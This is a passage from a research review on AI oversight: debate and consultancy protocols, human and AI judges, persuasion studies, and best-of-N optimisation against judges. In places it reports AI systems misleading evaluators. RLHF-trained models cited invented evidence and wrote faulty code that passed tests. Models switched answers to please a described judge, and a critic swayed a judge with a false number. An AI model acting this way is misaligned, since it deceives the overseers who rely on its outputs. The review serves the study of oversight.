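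Opus 4.5, by contrast, often rejected correct answers to puzzles it could not have solved itself when it read only the solution. Adding the critic's opening raised its approvals of correct solutions by 33.3 points, but also raised its approvals of wrong ones by 8.5. The critic's opening cut approvals of wrong solutions by 20.5 points with Gemini and by 35.0 with the larger Qwen pair. So debate produced fewer false approvals than consultancy in all three pairings, but not always fewer than showing the judge only the solution.

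### Why rebuttals added nothing

In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues think that once the judge has the critic's objection and is willing to check it, more advocacy rarely changes the outcome. The rules may have contributed, because a critic could not withdraw an objection after the proposer had answered it. For labelling answers, they suggest a shorter procedure in which a model writes a solution, an independent critic checks it once, and the judge reads both. They make no claim about training, where rebuttals might still be useful.

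A second consultant was not a good substitute for the critic. In a preliminary test, two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution independently. Compared with ordinary consultancy, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 2.1 points, and the smaller one's fell by 5.6. This setup differs from the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues, in which the consultants defended opposite answers and the judge could compare the two cases.

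The result fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the exchange of replies allows a weak judge to settle hard questions. The theoretical protocols also prescribe what each side must state at each turn, while the debaters in these experiments mostly argued in ordinary prose. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how far free-form debate can serve as a method of oversight.

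### How the baseline changes the gain

The 14-point gain on code partly reflects a poor baseline. Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen pair's solutions and speeches but reran the judging with a simpler prompt, a stronger judge, or both.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
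| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The gain shrank because consultancy improved, while debate stayed almost the same. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example of its own. The smaller judge followed these instructions badly. Even in some debates where the proposer and critic were both right, it invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and overruled them. Without the instructions, it did much better in consultancy.

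The researchers regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points in those experiments might also shrink. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because that judge then produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

In the last two rows of the table, the judge is the same model as the proposer and critic. The remaining gain is 3.3 points with the original prompt and a statistically insignificant 1.9 points with the simpler one. This is similar to the 2024 finding that Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing from debates between copies of itself.

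### Mathematics and unreliable answer keys

Ground truth can be unreliable on tasks like these. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the judge approved 90% of the solutions that failed the benchmark's tests after debate, and 30% after reading only the solution. The researchers traced the difference to errors in the benchmark. One task asks for a series with one value for each day between two dates, both included. For 1 to 10 January that is ten values, but the tests accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and when the judge approved them, its approval was counted as an error. An automated review flagged faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, and the researchers released a corrected version of the benchmark.

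Mathematics had the problem that answer keys cover only the final answer, not the reasoning. In one pilot debate, a proposer reached the right number using a claim it hadn't proved, and the critic accepted the claim without testing it. In another, the critic endorsed a wrong answer of 300 to a problem about sharing out candy. The paper from May therefore left mathematics out of its main results.

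In the June rewrite, Elasky and colleagues added three sets of difficult competition problems, after correcting many of the labels in one of them. These are the judge's macro-F1 scores on mathematics:

| Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
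| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The researchers count the first two pairings as successes for debate, which gives five out of eight across code, puzzles and mathematics. But consultancy has the lowest score in every row. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the consultant's speeches led judges to agree with wrong answers much more often.

Showing the judge the bare solution takes less compute than either protocol, so a training method has to beat that baseline too. Debate did not beat it with gpt-oss (0.746 against 0.750) and did worse with the small Qwen pair (0.575 against 0.625). Only the larger Qwen pair clearly benefited. On the puzzles, the gains remain when measured against this baseline. With Gemini, for example, the judge scored 0.719 on the bare solution and 0.906 with full debate.

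### Objections to the game and the measure

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections in the comments on the blog post. One was that macro-F1 favours judges that approve and reject about equally often. Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. The judge that approves half of them has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the one that approves 90% scores about 0.40. If consultancy makes judges approve more often, debate could score better without making judges any better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

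Elasky and colleagues agreed that this was a problem with the preprint and checked how much it mattered. For the larger Qwen pair on code, they calculated the score a judge would get by guessing at random while approving as many solutions as the real judge. That score was 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so the difference in approval rates explains only about one point of the 14-point gap.

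They also used Youden's J, the share of correct solutions that the judge approves minus the share of incorrect ones it approves. This is the same a − b that measures a consultant's incentive to be right, and it is zero for a judge that guesses at random, however often it approves. By this measure, debate was significantly better than consultancy in the same five pairings. Plain accuracy was also higher with debate in all five, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

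The commenter also objected that letting the critic agree with the proposer makes the game less adversarial. The commenter wrote that it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial version. A critic that isn't rewarded for winning has no reason to mislead the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would resist a critic that tried to.

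The researchers accepted that their game is not adversarial and described how they might turn it into a training method. When the proposer and critic disagree, one would gain reward and the other would lose it. When they agree, both would lose reward if they are wrong and receive nothing otherwise. The researchers want to train models on this game and on the zero-sum version. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a more cooperative procedure, because debate gives models an incentive to persuade the judge, which may not always lead to the truth.

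Another reader pointed out that each judge came from the same model family as its critic. A judge may find arguments from a related model easier to follow, which would exaggerate the benefit of debate. It may also share the critic's blind spots and so miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were the more likely problem and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

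## Human judges, prior beliefs and persuasion

A person judging an AI's argument doesn't share the model's blind spots, but usually has an opinion about the question and often about the AI. The reading tests avoided prior opinions about the questions by using obscure science fiction stories. On a question about vaccines or the climate, people may accept an argument because it agrees with them, because it is fluent, or because they assume the AI knows best. These reasons have little to do with whether the answer is right, but training a model on people's verdicts rewards it for persuading them in these ways.

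Language models seem to have their clearest lead over people in fluency. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, and five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it above people on clarity, confidence and formality, but level with them on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they had picked as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. The experiment can't show how often the persuasive side was also correct, because debating motions have no answer key.

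### Controversial claims before judges with opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues used claims that are either true or false but about which people hold strong views (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). They first recruited people in the United States with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, going by their opinions on vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. Each participant evaluated several claims, after talking either to two copies of GPT-4o defending opposite answers or to one copy defending a single answer.

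Judges assessing COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time after debate, 10.0 percentage points more than after consultancy. The gain was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues suggest that mainstream judges gained more because debate exposed them to competing evidence and counterarguments.

The difference between the two groups is less certain than the overall gain. After consultancy, the odds of a right verdict (the probability of a right verdict divided by the probability of a wrong one) were 0.70 times as high for mainstream participants as for sceptics. After debate, they were 1.10 times as high. Neither ratio differs significantly from 1. A direct test of whether the protocol changed the effect of prior belief gave a p-value of 0.13, so both groups may have benefited equally.

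#### Why the gain was smaller on climate change

On claims about climate change, debate beat consultancy by only 3.8 points, but the design had changed as well as the topic. For COVID-19 claims, the researchers assigned the consultant's side, so some participants heard a false answer defended with nobody to contradict it. For climate change claims, the consultant chose its own side, and it chose the correct one 92.5% of the time.

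A judge who always believed a consultant that accurate would also score 92.5%, so a debate that exposed every one of the consultant's errors would add at most 7.5 points to that judge's accuracy. The actual gain was 3.8 points, about half of that. It could also have come from participants who distrusted a correct consultant and then accepted the same answer after hearing the other side fail to refute it.

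Much of debate's advantage on COVID-19 may therefore reflect how badly a lone advocate for a false answer can mislead people. It is weaker evidence of what debate adds for someone who would otherwise ask a good model and believe it. The topics differ too much to attribute the whole 6.2-point difference to the consultant's freedom to choose.

The climate design is closer to how people use AI, but as in any open consultancy, a high score can come from the model's knowledge alone.

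#### What the advocates relied on

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts and counted a strategy only when both models found it. The most common strategy was presenting evidence that conflicted with a claim. It appeared for 67% of the claims that debaters argued over and 43% to 56% of those that consultants argued. Appeals to emotion, attempts to build rapport and personal stories were rare.

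Consultants used a slightly different mix when they defended false answers.

| Strategy | Consultant defending a false answer | Consultant defending the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence, sceptical judges | 43% | 52% |
| Conflicting evidence, mainstream judges | 48% | 56% |
| Appeal to critical thinking, sceptical judges | 20% | 15% |
| Appeal to critical thinking, mainstream judges | 23% | 15% |

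These differences are too small to help a judge spot a false case. The advocate for the wrong answer also cited evidence nearly half the time, so the presence of evidence is a poor guide to the truth unless someone can check it. Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues relied mostly on quotations, but those were reading tests in which software confirmed each quotation. A reference to a study of masks takes much more work to confirm than a line from a story.

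#### Machine judges with human opinions

In the second part of the study, GPT-4o acted as the judge, using personas that each had the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other traits of one of the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people.

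Rahman and colleagues see the persona judges as promising supervisors. The persona judges are less convincing as a substitute for testing people, because they are eight points more accurate than the people they imitate and so don't reproduce some of those people's mistakes. On individual claims after debate, the persona judges agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time and the plain judges 67.9%, while chance agreement is 50%. After consultancy, the personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

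### Deference to a model that is usually right

A judge's opinion of the AI can distort the verdict even when the judge has no opinion about the question. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is the related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and give contrary information too little attention. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both in two experiments. Participants knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

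#### Talking to the model

Each of the 192 participants in the first experiment answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban (an invented language). Few people could answer these unaided, and participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly.

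Participants' accuracy rose to 71%, only four points below the 75% the model would have scored alone. But they did much better on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. The model was wrong on one question per participant, 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of those (37.5%) correctly. Their overall accuracy implies that they answered about 82% correctly when the model was right.

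People accepted the model's answer about 82% of the time when it was correct (a in the consultancy notation) and 62.5% of the time when it was wrong (b), so the incentive a − b is only about 0.2. People probably resisted the model's errors even less often than these figures suggest, because in 20 of the 72 cases where they rejected a wrong answer, the model had argued for the correct one during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

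Reading arguments for both answers made people more cautious. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability a participant gave to the model's answer. Participants who had read both arguments moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 on average, and the others by 1.60. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% or 83%, respectively. Those who had read both arguments were also more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

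Seeing both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. It also made people's probability estimates worse on average, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for participants who saw no arguments. When a model is right three times out of four, people do well by simply believing it, so anything that makes them more cautious will worsen their scores on most questions. Caution helps only on the questions where the model is wrong, which are the ones that need oversight.

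The researchers also tested whether good questioning could become useful training data. They promised half the participants a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5, by imitating their way of questioning, raised its accuracy on 72 new questions from 75% to at least 85%. Knowing about the bonus made no difference, and nobody's method reached the target. The closest, at 84.9%, used long exchanges that gave the model more room to reconsider its answer, so the gain may have come from the model's extra reasoning rather than the person's judgement.

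#### Looking things up

In the second experiment, people could check the model's claims. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants first gave a probability, then read an answer and justification from GPT-4, and then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. For half of the participants, GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up.

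People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, an insignificant difference. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-specialist.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second group, who earned a $15 bonus for each of 45 questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias. People who expect the model to be right may find support for one of its minor claims and take that as support for its conclusion. In one of the Lojban questions, for example, the model correctly translated "at the funeral", but that phrase appears in both options and so doesn't help to choose between them.

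The evidence for confirmation bias would be stronger if the study had tracked confidence in the same wrong answers among people who hadn't seen GPT-4's answer, because a web search may simply mislead amateurs on some questions. Ten people did answer the questions without any AI and were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 participants who had read the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to show that AI advice holds skilled researchers back, but their scores suggest it might.

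#### Knowing more than the model

Earlier research was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model helped. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the success came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the model otherwise. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit should shrink as models improve.

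Hiding the model's answer may not solve the problem, because a judge can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. In their example, a judge has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human aims. The judge knows the claim before seeing any evidence, knows that the model is usually right, and may work for a company that would like the claim to be true.

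They also wrote that they knew of no published protocol that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. Rahman and colleagues' climate experiment comes close to a counterexample, but its margin was only 3.8 points and GPT-4o was no longer a frontier model.

In Elasky and colleagues' puzzle experiment with Claude models, the AI judge also deferred, agreeing with the consultant every time. Its accuracy was therefore 60.8%, the share of the consultant's answers that were right, and its verdicts would have been useless as a training signal.

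### When methods that raise persuasion lower accuracy

In all of these experiments, the models had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training on human approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a standard RLHF recipe to train models on two tasks, answering questions about the QuALITY stories and solving programming problems, and gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge whether the outputs were correct.

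After training, people approved the outputs more often, but they were no more likely to be correct. People also became worse at judging the outputs, and the share of wrong ones they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 points on the programs. On the stories, the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programs, it wrote faulty code that still passed the tests its evaluators thought of. The researchers named the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because nobody had told the models to mislead anyone.

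The study became a standard reference for the danger of rewarding persuasion, but its evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The models were small and are now several generations old. Reviewers who later examined the paper's code argued on the LessWrong forum that bugs in the training setup made this kind of reward hacking far more likely than it would be in practice. They did not find the effect after correcting one of the experiments, though they didn't dispute the general concern that optimizing for human approval can teach a model to mislead.

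*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence on a larger scale. The researchers had 19 language models talk with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues, measured how far people's opinions moved, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Additional training for persuasion raised the models' effect by up to 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by up to 27%. These gains were larger than those from using a bigger model or tailoring arguments to the person.

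The methods worked largely by getting models to pack more information into the conversation. When they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate, though this doesn't mean that the false claims themselves persuaded people. A model pressed to produce many facts and figures may run out of accurate ones, and a reader who can't check them will be impressed by how many there are. Whether the falsehoods themselves persuade matters little for a training signal, since a judge who rewards dense, specific arguments will reward invented details along with real ones.

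In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were better than champion debaters at changing people's minds and almost three times as effective as paid canvassers at getting people to give real money. Human judges can therefore no longer count on being able to resist a skilled AI advocate.

These findings fit the consultancy results of Khan and colleagues better than their debate results, because people in the political experiments heard from one model and had nothing to check its claims against. Political opinions also have no answer key, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether individual claims were accurate, not whether people ended up with the right view.

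### Arguing for and against one's own answer

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, an advocate should argue better when it is sincere. Debate experiments usually test this by comparing arguments for correct and incorrect answers. But a person who sincerely believes something false isn't lying, and may defend it as well as an opponent defends the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore began by measuring the models' own opinions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

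Carro and colleagues used questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and counted a model's most common answer as its belief. They discarded any question where rewording it changed a model's answer, which left 145 of the original 300. "Belief" here means only a stable answer, and the researchers describe their method of measuring it as relatively weak.

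#### Catering to the judge

Before a debate or consultancy, a model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. The researchers had written the description to clash with the model's own answer. In one case, a model that had put duty above punishing a wrongdoer read that its judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice.

All four models often switched to the side that the judge would favour, but they rarely switched when the researchers asked the same question without describing a judge. This is sycophancy, or telling people what they seem to want to hear, and it affected the models' choice of answer as well as their wording.

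Having an opponent didn't reliably discourage models from switching to the judge's view. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would contradict them, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. This is a problem for open consultancy and open debate, which depend on the advocate choosing the answer it can best defend. If the advocate knows or can guess the judge's opinions, the easiest answer to defend may be the one the judge already holds. Carro and colleagues only described the judge to the models and did not train them on the verdicts. A model trained by an identifiable group of raters could learn their opinions from the rewards.

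#### Whether sincerity persuades

The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model. The researchers told it to be objective and did not give it the persona. In simultaneous debates, all four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own answer than when they argued against it. Consultants also persuaded the judge more often when arguing for their own answer, whether they had chosen that side or the researchers had assigned it.

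Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions could also explain it. In repeated trials of the same question, Haiku picked the same side about 85% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku's opinions resembled those of the advocates, as seems likely for models trained on similar text, an advocate defending its own answer would usually be defending the one Haiku already favored. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have models that agree with an answer and models that disagree with it all argue for that answer, then compare the results. The study also had no human judges.

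A separate test suggested the opposite. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own answer (sincere) and one against it (insincere), without knowing which was which. It usually rated the insincere argument as clearer and more relevant. Insincere arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, for whom lying takes mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether it applies to AI. Whatever the cause, the models' insincere arguments appeared to be of higher quality but lost more often. Human raters who scored clarity and evidence separately from the verdict might therefore reward models for arguing against their own answers.

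If the advantage of sincerity comes from the honesty that models learn in RLHF, later training for persuasion could wear it away.

#### The last word

Speaking order had a clear effect in sequential debates, where the debaters take turns. The second speaker has read the first speaker's latest argument, and nobody answers the second speaker's closing argument. Carro and colleagues counted the second speaker's wins in 290 sequential debates for each of the six pairs of models. If the judge had no preference for either position, the second speaker would win about 145 debates, and chance would rarely change that total by more than 17. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest debater against one of the weakest.

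Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges were about as accurate with sequential debates as with simultaneous ones. This is compatible with judges preferring the last speaker. If the advocate for the correct answer speaks second half the time, that preference helps the correct answer as often as it hurts it, so average accuracy barely changes. But each verdict still depends partly on who spoke last, so using verdicts as a reward would credit a model for its place in the order, adding noise that training has to average out. If the same model always spoke last, or the same kind of answer was always defended last, the error would be systematic.

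In a simultaneous debate, experimenters can show the judge the same arguments in both orders and average the verdicts, as Carro and colleagues did. They couldn't do this with sequential debates, because each reply refers to what came before it. To balance the order in a sequential debate, experimenters have to run a second debate with the other side speaking first.

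## Optimising arguments by sampling and search

Best-of-N sampling imitates training on a judge's verdicts by keeping only the drafts the judge scores highest. Khan and colleagues used it to make debaters more persuasive. Researchers can also apply it to a proposer's answers to test whether the answers a judge scores highest are more often correct, as training would require.

### How closely sampling resembles training

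The main evidence that best-of-N can stand in for training comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human preferences are expensive to collect, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against one of these using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell.

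They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far a model's outputs have moved from where they started. For best-of-n, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of this number, the true score closely followed d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the small reward model. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and declines afterwards. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they went on to n = 60,000.

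Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same gain. But the curves of true score against the small model's score looked similar for the two methods, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Best-of-N is therefore a fair guide to where optimization against a judge is heading, but it poorly predicts how far training would take it.

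How much optimization a reward model can withstand also depends on how much data it has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimization risks chasing the reward model's errors. The law held for best-of-N and for a method that directly raises the probability of high-scoring outputs.

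In both studies, one model optimizes against one fixed scorer. A debate has a second player, whose moves change the score.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment extended best-of-N to both players. They built a tree of possible debates for each question:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the proposer, writes 50 solutions.
2. The same model, as the critic, writes 50 critiques of each solution. Its prompt forbids it to concede.
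3. As the proposer again, it writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judges every branch by saying "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The branch's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

This takes about 52,500 calls to Sonnet, at a cost of roughly $500 per question. Judging adds about $3.

The researchers then work backwards from the end of the debate to calculate what each player would choose. For each critique, the proposer favours the rebuttals with the highest scores. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques that leave the solution with the lowest score. The proposer then favours the solutions that do best against that critic. The proposer accuracy is the total probability of the correct solutions.

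Each choice follows the same rule. Suppose a player draws n items at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the best. The probability that it keeps the item with rank r, where rank N is the best, is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution's probability rises from 2% to 18%. No solution can become more than n times as likely as before. Because the rule is a formula, the researchers can change how hard each player optimizes without generating new text.

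In an invented example, the proposer has written three programs. A and B are correct, while C looks neater but fails on one unusual input. The proposer uses best-of-2, which selects the top-ranked program with probability 5/9, the middle one with probability 3/9 and the bottom one with probability 1/9.

The judge, reading only the programs, scores A at 0.6, B at 0.3 and C at 0.8. A proposer that chose at random would submit a correct program 67% of the time and have an average score, or win rate, of 57%. With best-of-2, it submits C, the incorrect program, five times out of nine, which raises its win rate to 68% and lowers its accuracy to 44%.

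Now the critic writes two critiques of each program. A scores 0.7 after one critique and 0.5 after the other, while B scores 0.5 and 0.3. For C, one critique misses the flaw and the score stays at 0.8, but the other identifies the input that breaks the program and the score drops to 0.1. If the critic picks one at random, each program's expected score is the average of its two scores. A critic that uses best-of-2 submits the more damaging critique three quarters of the time.

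| What the judge reads | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Win rate | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 68% | 44% |
| Program and a random critique | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 53% | 67% |
| Program and a best-of-2 critique | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 45% | 89% |

### What the critic and the rebuttal added

The real experiments used 28 questions from three sets. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 contains grid puzzles, and miniF2F contains mathematical theorems. The proposer has to prove the theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

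When the proposer was optimised against the judge alone, going from a single sample to best-of-20 raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the optimisation raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic countered this exploitation of the judge on both LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy.

Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but reduced it on miniF2F, where the proposer's win rate rose sharply. To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, the researchers gave a lone proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the lone proposer did better on miniF2F. Lean proofs seem to benefit more from uninterrupted thinking than from critiques.

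Optimising the critic, unlike adding one, made almost no difference to accuracy, which was about the same with a best-of-10 critic as with one that simply followed its prompt. The same was true of rebuttals. These patterns held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 more questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right.

The effect varied between questions. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, a better critic helped because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. On one problem where even the best critiques contained no such input, optimizing the critic lowered accuracy.

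One successful critique persuaded the judge that a solution was wrong by using a false number, which shows how little the judge was checking. The program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with several arms, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critique tested the formula on a tree with two arms of one point each, but an arithmetic mistake made the formula's answer of 6 look right, and the judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the score fell to zero. The formula is wrong, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the end of one arm and then four more on average to reach the end of the other.

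A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment, found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Using the same critiques to find the most damaging one added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal. Much of the critic's benefit may therefore come from a steadier estimate of the judge's opinion rather than from the contest between the players. A training run that shows the judge only one critique per solution would get a noisier reward than the tree suggests.

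Even in theory, a critic that optimizes harder doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) studies a model in which a proposer and a responder learn over many rounds. In one example, if each minimizes its worst possible loss, every strategy is equally good for the responder, and the protocol can make many mistakes. The number of mistakes stays small if they instead minimize regret, which is how much worse they do than they could have done in hindsight.

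### What the tree cannot show

The researchers at Arcadia Alignment do not claim that optimising the critic is useless. As selection becomes stronger, their estimates rest on fewer critiques and become too noisy to reveal a small gain. The questions may also have been too easy. A trained critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary critic, and best-of-20 may not push the proposer that far. The reinforcement learning runs by Kenton and colleagues are more direct evidence on whether the critic needs training.

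Best-of-N also can't show what a model learns from one question and applies to another. In reinforcement learning, a trick that fools the judge on every question is rewarded every time, so the model can quickly come to rely on it. Best-of-N doesn't change the model between questions, so the trick appears only as often as the model already uses it. A protocol could therefore do well under best-of-N but still fail in training.

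The researchers describe success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. That it is necessary is an assumption. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher true score than best-of-N, so a weak result from sampling doesn't rule out a better one from training. The researchers trust the direction of the curves more than their height, and note that even the direction is less certain with two players.

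Longer debates were also unaffordable, because each extra round multiplies the number of calls. The debaters wrote without reasoning privately first, which saved money. As a result, a critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. The one-word judge is also unlike the judges used in training, which normally reason first. The researchers used it because its probabilities give a fine-grained score, whereas a handful of votes would leave many solutions tied. On LiveCodeBench, a judge that reasoned before each of eight votes gave similar results, except that accuracy was higher when the proposer optimized against the judge alone.

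The 28 questions were also unusual, because the researchers chose ones that Sonnet got right between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. They did not test how much the results depended on the prompts.

### Debating over a few pixels

When a game has few possible moves, researchers can search for the best move instead of sampling. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from either four or six of its pixels, chosen at random. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six.

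In the game, two agents could see the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose between the two digits. The agents weren't trained. They chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game and using the judge to score the outcomes.

When the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest agent won 85.2% of the games with four pixels and 88.9% with six. When the liar could wait and win with any wrong digit the judge favoured, the honest agent won only 59.7% and 74.4%. Committing to a digit in advance stops the liar from changing its claim to suit the pixels already shown.

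Irving and colleagues compared debate with randomly chosen pixels, but not with pixels chosen by a single agent. They also kept the judge fixed. Training the judge alongside the agents would have required knowing the right answer during the game, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Agents that optimize only partly

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, published in August 2026, adds the missing comparison. It uses MNIST, the clothing images of FashionMNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10, plus a "whitened" version of each, in which simple statistical differences between the classes no longer reveal the answer. It divides each image into 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them.

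The agent commits to a class, such as "7" or "shirt". In consultancy, it then chooses all four cells. In debate, an opponent chooses two of them to make the judge doubt the agent's answer. The main measure is selection accuracy, the share of images for which the agent commits to the true class. This is the experiment's version of proposer accuracy.

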